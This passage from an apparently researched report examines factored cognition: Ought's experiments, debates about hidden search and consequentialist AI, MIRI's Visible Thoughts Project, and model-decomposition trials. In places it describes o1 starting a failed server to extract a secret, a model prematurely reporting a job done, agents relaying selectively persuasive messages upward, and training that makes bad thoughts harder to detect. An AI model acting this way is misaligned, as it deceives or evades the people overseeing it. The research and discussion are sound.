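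Another commenter supported him with a story from a shared house. Early in the Covid pandemic, the housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then agreed that everyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of infection. Although they all trusted each other to report honestly, the price still saved them a lot of negotiation.

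Wei Dai accepted the story but not the conclusion. Working out how an action burdens someone else may take a lot of labour, but HCH has unlimited free labour. Wei Dai asked why a group with that labour and common goals would still have the problems of real organisations. Wei Dai was also sceptical of HCH, for this and other reasons.

Wentworth replied, in part, that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. He also described how a tree of well-meaning agents could go wrong. Suppose an agent far down the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with a persuasive argument attached. The agent above finds this convincing and passes it on. In an enormous tree, many such messages will appear, and agents at each level choose which ones to send further up,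 so the messages that reach the top have been repeatedly selected for persuasiveness, even if no agent intends this. Shah agreed that such selection could become a major problem, but he didn't think real organisations provide good evidence that it is enough to make teams worthless.

Wentworth gave more weight to the point about cost. If extra coordinators could fix organisations, he would expect organisations to spend the largest share of their budgets on them, and most do not. He took this as a sign that each additional coordinator helps less than the last. But he acknowledged that managers, who do most of the coordinating and also decide whom to hire, may avoid hiring coordinators who would compete with them for influence.

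Wentworth fully accepted only one of Shah's differences, which concerns preparation. A group works better if its members have learned an elaborate shared method, but the total time needed to teach people grows with the size of the group. If the training takes ten hours, a thousand people need 10,000 hours of it. Copies of one model need the training only once. Shah had the impression that Relay's players could have done significantly better with a method agreed in advance. "This one I buy", Wentworth wrote. He added that if the proposals depended on this advantage, their supporters should say so more prominently and make testing it on people a high priority. He thought some of Ought's work roughly did that, and knew of nobody else who was.

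A direct test would give a small group months to develop its method and then test the group on problems it had not seen. Ought moved in this direction when it gave Relay fixed teams, but then dropped the game.

The last difference Shah named was size, since a tree of some 2^100 agents could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies' problems seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any failing idea by supposing that everything changes at some enormous scale. Shah conceded that size helps only if a small group of copies already does at least slightly better than one copy. He believed it would, partly because small human teams seemed to him to do better than individuals.

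Shah and Wentworth ended up comparing imagined groups of copies of themselves. Shah imagined a coalition of Shahs, with time to adapt a method to their needs, doing much better than one Shah. Wentworth imagined a tree of Wentworths, most of whom declined to take part. He thought a whole group of Wentworths would basically do fine, mainly because it wouldn't use very many of them, and that a small team would do far better than he does alone. But he distrusted this picture, because most people probably believe that an organisation made of copies of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and most of them are probably wrong.

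### How much a failure should change anyone's mind

Many people expected Ought's experiments to fail. Shah recalled, with some uncertainty, that Ought focused on the hardest cases to find where factored cognition was shakiest. In a separate discussion, someone asked whether amplification might work even if nobody could ever show a group of people with limited time solving the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. Shah said yes. He didn't expect a small number of people to manage this without additional tricks, and he didn't think Ought did either. From early on, Ought had talked about ways to get larger trees, such as automating some of the splitting or storing strategies for reuse.

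Shah then distinguished experiments whose success would support an argument for safety from experiments whose failure would show the idea to be hopeless. He thought Ought had historically chosen the first kind, and that this explained its interest in such difficult tasks.

A small calculation shows how much this choice matters. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that someone considers the factored cognition hypothesis as likely to be true as false. The test is so hard that it fails with probability 0.90 even if the hypothesis is true, because the participants lack practice, time or good software. If the hypothesis is false, it fails with probability 0.97. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the hypothesis is true becomes

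after a failure: 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.97) ≈ 0.48

after a success: 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.03) ≈ 0.77

A failure therefore lowers the probability by only two percentage points, while a success raises it by 27. Weighted by their likelihood, these changes cancel out, because this person expects a success only about one time in fifteen.

An easier test behaves differently. Suppose that well-trained teams with 30-minute turns work on problems that look easy to split, and that they fail with probability 0.20 if the hypothesis is true and 0.70 if it is false. (These numbers are invented too.)

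| Test | Fails if true | Fails if false | Belief after failure | Belief after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 0.90 | 0.97 | 48% | 77% |
| Easier | 0.20 | 0.70 | 22% | 73% |

This person learns about as much from a success in either case, but a failure counts strongly against the hypothesis only when the test is the easier one. Goldhaber's plans for Relay fit the pattern Shah describes. He explained under *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that if groups had found this kind of problem-solving easy, Ought might have gone on to hold competitions between teams to develop the best strategies. The groups found it hard, and he could conclude little from that.

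Failing the very hard test also barely changes strong opinions. A sceptic who starts at 5% ends at 4.7% after a failure, and an optimist who starts at 80% ends at 79%. Both would have expected this result. Even ten independent failures of the very hard test would only take someone from 50% to 32%, and Ought's trials were not independent, because the same short turns and inexperienced participants could have spoiled several of them.

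This defence of the hypothesis depends heavily on the figure of 0.90, and there is a case for a lower one. Ought picked puzzles that its volunteers could supposedly solve in 90 minutes or less, and Shah himself had thought a 45-minute puzzle much more feasible than the cubes. If a true hypothesis would have led to failure only 60% of the time, the same result should move an undecided person from 50% to 38%, a shift that is no longer negligible. "Failure" is also a crude description of 40 chains that ended in many different ways. A sceptic could say that players failed in the way the argument from companies predicts, by spending their turns reconstructing what others knew. That seems right to me, but an optimist would expect the same from untrained players.

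Nobody in the discussion had stated probabilities of this kind before the experiments. Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, raised a related problem in her reply to Wentworth, which she posted as jungofthewon. She thought people could trade real-world examples for and against factored cognition forever, and found it more interesting to ask how alignment researchers could update on one another's results. She wondered what preregistration (committing to a prediction and a method before seeing the data) would look like in the field, and what could serve as its institutional memory. Wentworth answered that everyday experience supplies far more evidence than experiments do, using far fewer resources, and that researchers who make little use of it will progress much more slowly.

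### How the human experiments ended

In Ought's January 2020 report on claim trees, judges had some success at spotting bad steps in short arguments. The report reads like the start of a longer programme. Ought proposed a remedy for each main type of error but had not yet tried any of them. It considered a closer comparison of shallow and deeper trees among the most interesting follow-ups. Eventually it wanted judges to spot-check complex arguments by experts in fields the judges knew nothing about.

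Ought published no later report on experiments of this kind. In October 2020 it mentioned in passing that it had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and had since built Elicit, then a tool for making and tracking forecasts. The announcement, Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), lists factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate as "yet unproven approaches" that AI would probably need to forecast better than people. So Ought had neither given up on the idea nor decided that the experiments supported it.

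Ought gave a fuller explanation in its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session held in August 2022, a few days after Wentworth's post. Ought said choosing the right task for its experiments had felt about as hard as choosing how to split it up. It could have used essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, Ought found it hard to tell whether a simpler task would have been a better test or whether the method just didn't work. The findings seemed brittle, and Ought doubted they would hold up in real use. It thought a product with users would at least show which tasks mattered.

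The same preference for practical feedback led Ought to change Elicit. While working on forecasts, Ought realised that for many questions the bottleneck was the research and reasoning behind the forecast, so it turned Elicit into a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. In 2022 Ought described Elicit as based on task decompositions that humans can understand, and said it was supervising the steps and deliberately moving away from training on final results. By its own account, Ought was still pursuing factored cognition, but it no longer measured how well isolated people could do it.

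This history was easy to miss. Around 2023, Wei Dai commented on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), the LessWrong notice of the claim-tree report, asking whether this was the final update, since the results did not seem very conclusive and the further experiments had apparently never appeared. Wei Dai also asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. This was the only comment on the notice, and nobody had replied by September 2025. Much of the answer was already public, but in a question-and-answer thread on another forum. If a researcher who had followed the subject since 2018 missed it, others probably did too.

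Wentworth wrote that Christiano's fallback plan in 2019 had been to return to more foundational research, and that three years later he had basically done so. Christiano did turn to theory, and in 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, which began with theoretical work. It is less clear that Ought's results were the reason, and even if he lost interest in this kind of experiment, he may still have thought well of the idea behind it. During 2020, after the experiments had ended, Ought announced donations of $3.8 million, including $900,000 from Christiano. He had also told the reader who asked about his forecast that he was happy with the progress on easier questions, though it was slow.

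Wentworth also worried about newcomers. He wrote that AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course through which many people entered the field, had a whole section on splitting up problems but, to his knowledge, didn't mention the Ought experiment. He said the course did include two papers that got acceptable results by picking tasks that are easy to split and programming the splits in advance. He was recalling the syllabus from when he last checked it, but if he was right, many new researchers heard about the proposal without learning that anyone had tried it on people.

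Some researchers were still interested in factored cognition. At the question-and-answer session, someone asked whether anybody outside Elicit was researching it. Ought answered that it wasn't sure, but cited Wentworth's complaint about newcomers as a sign that some people were. It then named Sam Bowman at New York University, Alex Gray at OpenAI and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind as explicitly interested in the idea.

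## Why writing about consequentialist AI kept its view

Wentworth wrote about Ought's results because he thought they confirmed what he already believed. The best-known texts that expect advanced AI to plan by hidden search barely discuss those results, if at all, and they described planning in much the same way in 2022 and 2025 as they had before anyone played Relay. These writers may not have known about the results, may not have cared, or may have had good reasons to think them irrelevant.

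### Three accounts of planning

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper that defines search by a system's internal structure, notes that training is itself a search through possible settings of a network's numbers. Hubinger and colleagues ask when training will produce a network that runs a search of its own, which they call a *mesa-optimizer*. One reason to expect this is that the network may face varied tasks. A network that has to escape from a hundred known mazes can store a hundred routes, but if every maze is new, a compact procedure for exploring routes will score better. The paper says only that this may happen under certain conditions, and that training may instead produce a collection of rules of thumb.

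Yudkowsky had worried about such inner searches for years and called them "demons". A commenter on *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of dangers, imagined him reading the 2019 paper and thinking only that someone had made the idea of demons publishable.

His own account of planning is looser about what happens inside the system. It appears in the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, which MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) describes as relatively unedited chat logs. Talking to the researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky described the dangerous kind of problem as a search for an input *x* that makes

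score(result(*x*))

high, where *result* gives what follows from an action and *score* rates it. He thinks humans do this imperfectly, in bits and pieces. Put a person in one environment and she gets food, and put her in a different one and she gets food again. Since different starting points lead to the same end, something in her must be steering towards it, whatever it looks like from the inside. By this behavioural standard, the tree of people who choose a transit system counts as a consequentialist. The 2019 paper's standard would require finding the search and saying which part of the system runs it.

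(Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any of this his main argument, because he fits his replies to the person he is talking to.)

In one of the 43 numbered points in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that it is hard, and probably impossible, to train a powerful system entirely on imitating what people write. "Words only trace our real thoughts", he writes, and the thinking beneath them cannot be put into any dataset. He allows an exception for a system capable enough to contain an inner intelligence that figures people out, but he would no longer call that imitation of human thought.

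Unwritten thought matters to factored cognition in two ways. A Relay player could pass on only what she could put into words, and a model trained to copy her would have to reproduce, from her writing alone, whatever she had worked out silently before she typed. Short steps are supposed to help with both problems by leaving less thought unwritten. Whether they help enough is an empirical question, and Ought's 400-character limit was a reasonable way to start testing this.

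### Ought in the record

*AGI Ruin* does not mention Ought, factored cognition, HCH or amplification. The list refers to very little research of any kind, so these omissions are weaker evidence of neglect than they seem. The systems it uses as evidence, such as AlphaZero and GPT-3, are all trained systems.

Ought does not come up in the opening conversation with Ngo on 5 September 2021, or in the participants' summaries of it. The logs are very long and may mention it in passing elsewhere, but Ought's results seem to have played no part in the argument. The closest the conversation comes is an exchange about something like a context limit. Ngo imagined an AI that is trained on scientific experiments lasting hours or days, and that loses track of what it is doing if it runs for a month. Yudkowsky agreed that one obvious way to reduce danger is to cap how much a system can attend to at once,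 and to raise the cap only as far as the task requires. He did not think that such tactics, even combined, would make the problem safe. A cap fails if traces of earlier events leak into what the system can still see, and he recalled a language model that had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled 4,000. Ought had seen a similar leak in its human experiments, where participants who worked on several questions from one tree began to guess the rest.

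In March 2021, Yudkowsky and Hubinger, both then at MIRI, commented on a draft by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra proposed that researchers practise on models that already know more than some people do, for instance about medicine, and find ways for those people to supervise them. Yudkowsky replied that such projects raise an important question: if some inputs can fool humans, how can they operate a system that is better than they are at finding inputs, without letting it fool them? He suggested a test in which a system must avoid fooling people who are easy to fool, while people who are harder to fool check the answers. Nobody in the exchange mentioned that Ought had built something similar in 2019, in which judges who couldn't read a music review had to withstand a malicious expert who had read it, and the experimenters knew the right answer.

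Hubinger and Cotra did discuss Christiano's programme. Hubinger wanted people to work directly on getting models to report everything they know, which was one of Christiano's aims at the time. Cotra answered that this work needed more conceptual clarity first, and that she hoped Christiano would come up with ideas for experiments soon. She was talking about that aim, not about splitting up tasks, but her answer still reads oddly because it came more than a year after Ought had finished a series of experiments that Christiano had helped to inspire.

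### From a hard goal to a search

The argument these writers rely on most would survive almost any result from Ought. It runs as follows:

1. A goal is hard if only a tiny fraction of the plans one could write down would reach it.
2. Suppose that somebody has a plan that does reach it, and that this is not luck.
3. Then some process must have separated this plan from the vast number of plans that fail.
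4. To separate them, the process must have depended on what the plans lead to.
5. So there has been a search by consequences, whoever carries out the plan.

Steps 1 to 3 are close to arithmetic. If a plan consists of 30 yes-or-no decisions and only one combination works, there are 2^30 candidates, or about a billion. In general, if a fraction *p* of plans succeeds, a reliable way of finding one has to supply

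log₂(1/*p*)

bits of selection, which is 30 in this example. A bit is the information needed to halve the number of candidates, and it has to come from somewhere.

The view therefore also applies to an AI that only gives advice. In a conversation recorded in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, one speaker says that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people wrongly locate it in the AI that decides and acts. An oracle that only prints plans has to do the same search. Yudkowsky made the same argument when Rohin Shah summarised his debate with Ngo, in a log published as MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Ngo had suggested a system that states plans without executing them. Yudkowsky answered that this is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough, in human hands, to save the world. When the discussion turned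 to whether there was an "agent" that wanted the goal, he said he would rather drop the word.

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* extends the argument to scientific research on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Nobody knows the steps of such research in advance, so developers have to specify the task by its outcome, and the AI has to overcome unforeseen obstacles that no list of instructions, however long, will fully cover. The paper concludes that the AI will be approximately consequentialist, in the sense that its behaviour is well described as taking actions to achieve an outcome.

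The argument is strong for goals of this kind but weaker for a goal that only looks hard, because the search for a solution may already have happened. A spider builds a web that very few random arrangements of thread would match, but natural selection did most of the searching over millions of years. Someone who follows a recipe for penicillin isn't searching either. Training can also do part of the search beforehand and leave the network with a store of good responses. The requirement that the AI deal with new obstacles is meant to rule out such cases, but it does so only to the extent that the obstacles are new.

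The argument from hard goals to search also does not establish where the search takes place. If thirty people each make one of the 30 decisions correctly, together they supply all the bits, and none of them needs to see the whole plan. But each person needs some way to tell which choice is correct. Suppose a lock has six dials of ten digits each. If nothing happens until all six are right, a thief may need a million attempts. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, sixty attempts are enough, and six thieves could take a dial each without talking to one another. Factored cognition assumes that hard problems give similar feedback on their parts, or that people can find questions whose answers provide it. The argument is compatible with problems that give such feedback and with problems that don't.

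Yudkowsky seems to think it matters where the search happens, at least in mathematics. He told Ngo that a fairly shallow AI might manage to prove a theorem only slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC Conjecture in number theory. An outer program like AlphaZero's could direct the search while the unreadable network recognised patterns. He expected an architecture with "search factored out" in this way to generalise to taking over the world more slowly than others, but added that it was no general recipe for safety. If proving theorems were enough to save the world, he said, this would immediately become the obvious line of research. He doubts that the same approach works for tasks in which the system has to model the world and the people in it.

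Showing that there is a hidden search, rather than just a search, therefore requires further premises about what training tends to produce and which designs developers will choose. Even a visible search would leave a problem that *AGI Ruin* raises separately. If a plan exploits facts people don't know, they may be unable to check its effects even though they can read every word of it. Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful plans require consequentialist reasoning. He was more optimistic partly because he thought the reasoning might turn out to be aimed at a good enough goal without much effort, which doesn't depend on the number of bits.

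### Five possible explanations

None of these texts explains why it omits Ought, so any explanation is an inference. But the documents show more clearly in some cases than in others that the authors held the belief in question.

The best-documented belief is that the danger comes from the trained parts, which the experiments did not include. In a 2017 Facebook exchange, Yudkowsky gave what he called an oversimplified account of his disagreement with Christiano. Christiano treats "learn this function" as a basic operation that machine learning can perform faithfully, and wants to combine many such operations into something aligned. Yudkowsky thinks a network able to predict complicated human judgments would already contain something as intelligent as a human, with aims of its own, so the scheme would fail before completing a single operation. Christiano called this account mostly correct.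 Ought had people perform the operations, so its results could not show what a network would do in their place, a limit already visible in the 2018 exchange. Somebody with Yudkowsky's view would therefore see no challenge to it in those results.

Christiano pressed Yudkowsky on this. He argued that the first round of amplification would use systems like those that already existed, so anyone who thought the first step impossible should be able to say which existing system would fail and how. He considered breaking a question into pieces a relatively easy case that probably worked with existing models. Shlegeris guessed that Yudkowsky would answer that networks need memory, attention and planning before they can help much, and that those additions would bring in the demons. On that guess, any system strong enough to test the worry would be too dangerous to use for the test.

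The sceptics also expected splitting to go badly. When Ngo suggested that a mind might naturally follow rules instead of pursuing outcomes, Yudkowsky first replied that bureaucracies and books of regulations would then work much more efficiently than they do. Wentworth wrote an essay on a similar idea. As the calculation about belief showed, people who start at 5% barely change their view when an experiment that was likely to fail anyway does fail. This explains why the results changed nothing, but not why nobody used them. Relay's players spent their turns rebuilding what others had failed to write down. That would have illustrated well the point in *AGI Ruin* that words capture only the surface of thought, but Yudkowsky did not use it. Perhaps he didn't know the details, or he considered the point too obvious to need an experiment.

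Even if the volunteers had solved all forty problems through clean chains of small tasks, their success would have proved little about training. A model trained on the records might have learned to write similar subquestions while arriving at its answers in some other way. *AGI Ruin* states the general principle that developers can score a system's outputs but have no general method for putting a particular property inside it. Christiano and colleagues had said much the same about distillation, after which the decomposition is gone. The conclusion about Ought's experiments is an inference that follows closely from what both sides had written, but none of these texts draws it.

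Competition is a further reason to discount even a good result, but it does not explain very well why writers on consequentialist AI ignored Ought's slowdown figures. *AGI Ruin* describes a trade-off between safety and usefulness, in which a weak system is harmless but cannot stop somebody else from building a strong one. Yudkowsky guesses that about five other developers would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. In 2017, Shlegeris attributed a similar objection to him, that imitating a series of ever smarter aligned agents would probably cost too much, and that someone would build the final system directly. A developer who needs twelve times as much work for the same answer, as Ought's reading groups did at best, would lose some or all of its lead. The figure for human readers may be a poor guide to machines, which can run many copies side by side. But anyone worried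 about such a slowdown had a reason to look at Ought's figures, because almost nobody else had measured it.

The last possibility is that the studies were too small and exploratory to count as evidence. Ought itself said so more than once. But this explanation has the least support, because there is no sign that people writing about consequentialist AI had examined the studies and judged them inadequate. Staff from organisations including MIRI had even taken part in the Mosaic sessions. Nor did Yudkowsky insist on large or conclusive experiments. In his comments to Cotra, he praised a 2020 study in which OpenAI trained a model to write better summaries from human feedback, and said he might have MIRI fund a proposal of that quality if it couldn't find money elsewhere. Unlike Ought's work, that study centred on a trained model, which points back to the first explanation.

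### The Visible Thoughts Project

MIRI tried to gather its own evidence on a closely related question. In November 2021, while it was publishing the conversations, MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project and offered about $1.2 million for a dataset. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, said that he and Yudkowsky wanted to find out how far modern AI systems could "factor their cognition through human-interpretable visible intermediates". This wording is very close to Ought's, though the announcement does not name Ought.

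The data would come from a text game in which a player types what her character does and a dungeon master writes what happens next. MIRI wanted the people writing as dungeon master to also write down their thoughts before each piece of story. In the sample, a student at a magical academy hears a shout at breakfast. The dungeon master notes that zombies are attacking, that the shout came from Morven, a hot-headed Fire mage, and that the student's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombies. The player reads only the roommate's remark that it sounded like Morven and that he hopes the academy isn't about to burn down.

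Each complete game would have about 1,000 steps. For each step, the story-master would write about 50 words of story and 250 words of thoughts that the player wouldn't see. MIRI estimated that each game would take two months of skilled work, and it wanted about a hundred games, or 30 million words. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten and $1 million to whoever could produce the next hundred.

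MIRI planned to use these data to retrain a language model in two modes. In one, the model would read the game so far and write the next thought. In the other, it would read the game and the thought, and write the next piece of story. If this worked, an untrained observer should be able to predict from the thoughts where the story was going. Someone who disliked the direction should be able to change the story in a controllable way by editing a thought. This second check matters because it tests whether the thoughts affect the story.

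A reader on LessWrong asked how the project related to Ought. The reader noted that Ought's proposals do the computation through subquestions, whereas a model could predict thoughts and story by unrelated mechanisms, in which case the thoughts would give no information about how it produced the story. Someone replied that this might depend on the order. A thought written after the story is a rationalisation, but if the thought comes first, the model at least has it as input when writing the story. Another reader worried that the human authors would rationalise too, and suggested that one person write the thoughts and another, with no other communication, write the next step. That would have turned the game into a small factored cognition experiment with two isolated participants.

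MIRI's design for the project had no isolation, since one author kept the entire story in mind for months. It did include the step missing from Ought's experiments, which was training a model on the written record. The announcement left open how the model would produce its thoughts internally, which limited what the project could show. Soares had little hope for alignment plans that rely on readable thoughts, but he wanted the evidence anyway. He also hoped the prize would attract someone able to run projects for MIRI without much supervision. MIRI had tried the project privately in mid-2021 and found that it went too slowly.

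The public attempt was slow as well. In January 2022 a team submitted the first partial game that met MIRI's standard. It had 266 steps and earned $5,320. That month, a reader posted a new paper under the announcement, in which researchers got large language models to reason better just by prompting them to write out intermediate steps. MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes in March 2023 and halved the rate for new games to $10 a step. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the end of the project. Neither hope had worked out, and the field had moved on, so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later.

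So the project did not show whether training on visible thoughts makes a model understandable. It is still the best evidence that these writers had some interest in testing how much thinking can happen in the open. MIRI budgeted more for it than the $900,000 Christiano donated to Ought in 2020. The project also suggests that they would have taken more notice of factored cognition experiments that ended with a trained model.

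### Christiano's reply and the charge of risking nothing

Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* within weeks with a long list of agreements and disagreements. He found it fairly plausible, but not at all obvious, that too much human thinking is hidden for imitation to produce a powerful system. Many methods lie between copying single steps of reasoning and training a system end to end on results. He thought five years of progress in language models had been significant evidence for imitation, enough to give it perhaps an even chance of being economically competitive when AI transforms the economy. He couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky should lose credit over this, and wished Yudkowsky would say what he expected to happen next.

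Christiano also objected to *AGI Ruin*'s account of how an AI would achieve a great technical feat. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can train an AI on a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, so its abilities must generalise far beyond its training. Christiano expected early powerful systems to train on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine these abilities in large projects that would at first involve many people, which is a loose, practical form of factored cognition. On imitation, he cited evidence from language models, not from Ought's volunteers. If the idea's leading defender made his case without the volunteers, it is less surprising that its critics ignored them too.

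His complaint about predictions is part of a broader charge that no experimental result could count against the view, if failures confirm that thinking doesn't divide into parts and successes would have been irrelevant to what happens inside a network. Ngo had raised a similar worry in 2021. He wanted advance predictions from Yudkowsky's theory of consequentialism because they help separate a precise idea from an evocative metaphor. In a reply that MIRI reproduced, Yudkowsky compared this to asking probability theory for a discovery like that of Neptune. He argued that Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world and can earn trust by predicting such discoveries, whereas an abstraction such as probability is a tool, and the right question is whether a particular thing in the world resembles it.

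That defence is reasonable for the argument from hard goals to search, which is mostly abstract, but it doesn't cover all the claims grouped under the view. The table below separates four of them. Its entries are this report's judgments, not these writers', about what the experiments could show.

| Claim | If isolated people had clearly succeeded | What their mixed results showed |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a hard goal takes a search somewhere | Nothing, since the group would have done the searching | Nothing |
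| Training tends to put the search inside the network | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| People's words leave out too much for powerful imitation | Some evidence against | Weak support |
| Short steps by people who see little can't add up to advanced work | Strong evidence against | Weak support |

The experiments could have counted against the claims in the lower half. If strangers with ten minutes each had worked their way through an unfamiliar textbook, it would have been hard to keep comparing them to a dog that operates a Turing machine. The claims in the upper half were not at risk, because the experiments addressed a different question. The charge is partly fair, since Yudkowsky never said in advance which claims the results could count against, or how much a given result would change his mind. He told Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out very little. He also said it would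 be contradicted by a demonstration that problems he thought were about search are not about search at all. No experiment with human volunteers comes close to demonstrating that.

The view did change in other respects. Yudkowsky granted in 2021 that GPT-3 was some evidence for a picture of AI progress close to Christiano's. MIRI wrote in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its team more than they expected. Some of them concluded that building dangerous AI might take few new ideas or none. This evidence came from trained systems, and it changed their opinion of how soon such an AI might arrive more than their opinion of how it would plan.

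### Planning and visible reasoning in 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Soares for general readers, keeps the central argument that training a system to succeed at many hard tasks tends to produce one that pursues outcomes persistently, because persistence leads to success. One of their examples is a security test of OpenAI's model o1. The model was supposed to break into a server and retrieve a secret, but the server had failed to start. The model found a way to start it and make it output the secret.

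The book takes account of models that, by then, wrote out long passages of reasoning before they answered. Its fictional AI, Sable, speaks English but does most of its thinking in long lists of numbers. The company that built Sable switched to this method because it improved performance and because a company that refused would have fallen behind. In this story, readable reasoning comes first and competition removes it, so hidden search is no longer simply a product of training. This makes the old worry about slow, readable systems more important to the argument than it was in 2018. It also makes the worry easier to test, since anyone can watch whether developers give up readable text.

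Others described the same development as good luck. A note accompanying *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by researchers from several organisations, recalled that many people in AI safety had expected opaque agents trained by trial and error, like OpenAI Five, which played a video game in 2018, the year of Relay and Mosaic. Instead, developers built models whose reasoning people can follow most of the time. The note urges developers to keep that reasoning readable for as long as they can, but warns that this may not be enough for a superintelligent AI, even one that still reasons in English. *AGI Ruin* had already argued that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts reduces their number but also makes them harder to detect.

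This later discussion does cite people from Ought. A passage reproduced on the page for *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends rewarding a model for each sound step of its reasoning, not just for a correct result, on the grounds that this is safer and more likely to keep the reasoning readable. For the safety claim, it cites the argument for supervising the process that Stuhlmüller and Byun made in a 2022 piece, written while they were building Elicit, and not the experiments with volunteers.

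## Language models in place of the human participants

Ought always intended its volunteers to stand in for trained models, which would eventually write the subquestions, answers and judgments. It used people first to find out whether the method worked at all. In 2019, while participants were still judging music reviews, Ought began to check how soon models could take over.

### Early trials with GPT-2 and GPT-3

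William Saunders led two small projects with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released that year. The first used Complex Web Questions, a dataset of questions that usually require combining two facts, such as "What role does the actress who played Martha Alston have in *Finding Nemo*?" GPT-2 split each question into parts, and the system searched Google for the parts and combined the results. About 30% of its answers were correct.

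The second project was about numerical estimates. For example, one can estimate the number of cells in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog, by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. Ought collected breakdowns like this from people and trained GPT-2 to produce them. On a separate set of questions, GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. To reach that rate, Ought had to put the data in a rigid format, with a slot for each quantity and another for the formula that combines them.

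Ought called these results weak evidence that training models to split up tasks might be promising. The 15% figure comes from a strict measure, since a split can be good without matching the one a person chose. The wording of the questions behind the 30% figure makes the split almost explicit, so that measure is lenient.

EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, ran a cleaner test on GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, with factored cognition explicitly in mind. The task was arithmetic with nested brackets, such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1), where deeper nesting requires more operations in sequence. In one condition, ten worked examples showed every intermediate step, and GPT-3 wrote out its own steps before answering. In another, the examples gave only problems and answers.

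| Depth | Steps written out | Answer only | Answer only, with added spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The last column is a control. A model that writes out its steps also does more computation, because the text is longer. EleutherAI therefore padded some problems with blank spaces to the same length, and GPT-3 did slightly worse. So the benefit came from what the model wrote, not from the extra length.

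In that test, a single model could see the whole problem and every earlier line. A second experiment was closer to Ought's question trees. One call to GPT-3 received a function and listed the values it depended on, other calls worked those out, and a further call combined them. This raised accuracy from 2.8% to 22% at the lowest depth, but only from zero to 0.9% at the highest. (One worked example in the published prompt gives f(5) as 5 and then calculates with the correct value, 44, so mistakes in the examples may have lowered the scores.)

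Splitting word problems into parts did not help GPT-3, which first had to work out which calculations each problem required. It scored between 21% and 22% on questions with five possible answers, about the same as guessing. Ought's volunteers had shown a similar pattern, in that splitting worked when the procedure was known but was much harder when someone had to discover it.

### Agents that hand over notes

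By late 2025, models could write software for hours at a time, and developers ran into Relay's problem. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a project outgrows the window, a new session has to take over with no memory of the old one. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. A *harness* is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and files.

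Anthropic's example was a request to build a copy of its chat website, claude.ai. Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best coding model, failed in two ways when it ran in a simple loop. It tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through, so the next session started with half-finished code and no explanation of what it was for. Later in a project, when much of the site already worked, a new session would prematurely report that the job was done.

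The harness replaced the loop with a fixed routine:

1. The first session writes a list of more than 200 features, each with instructions for testing it and an initial status of "failing". It also creates a progress log, a script that starts the website, and a history of the code from which later sessions can restore earlier versions.
2. Each later session reads the log, the history and the list. It then starts the website and checks that the basic functions still work.
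3. It chooses the most important unfinished feature and works on that one alone.
4. It tries the feature in a browser, as a user would, and may change the status to "passing" only after careful testing. The instructions forbid it to delete or rewrite a test.
5. It saves the code with a description of the change, adds a summary to the log, and leaves everything in working order.

Most of these steps have a counterpart in Relay.

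| Stage of a turn | Relay | Anthropic's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading in | Players read whatever others had left, sometimes for the full ten minutes | Sessions read a few files in a set order |
| Checking old code | Players often couldn't tell whether it was sound | Sessions test the site before adding to it |
| Choosing work | Players decided, and did best when the notes named a next step | Sessions take one feature from the list |
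| Handing over | Players invented their own habits for notes | The instructions require a log entry and working code |

Ought had noticed that Relay players did better when they prepared the next turn, wrote tests, and listed the tasks that were ready to do. The harness requires all three. Most of Relay's volunteers stopped before they had learned these habits, but a model needs only a page of instructions, and every copy gets the same page. Shah had claimed this advantage of preparation for copies of one agent, and Wentworth accepted it. Testing at the start of each turn would also have given the chain of 41 players a much better chance of catching its faulty line.

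But the harness is weak evidence about whether a group can work out for itself how to split a hard problem. Anthropic's engineers chose the routine, and the model filled in the list. A chat website is also a familiar product whose features one can simply name. AI Engineer (2026), in its account of a conference talk on the method, gives a browser and copies of the office programs Slack and Salesforce as typical requests. Anthropic reported no success rate. It also left open whether one general-purpose agent does better than a team of specialists. (Its "agents" differed only in their opening instructions.)

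### What happened when the models improved

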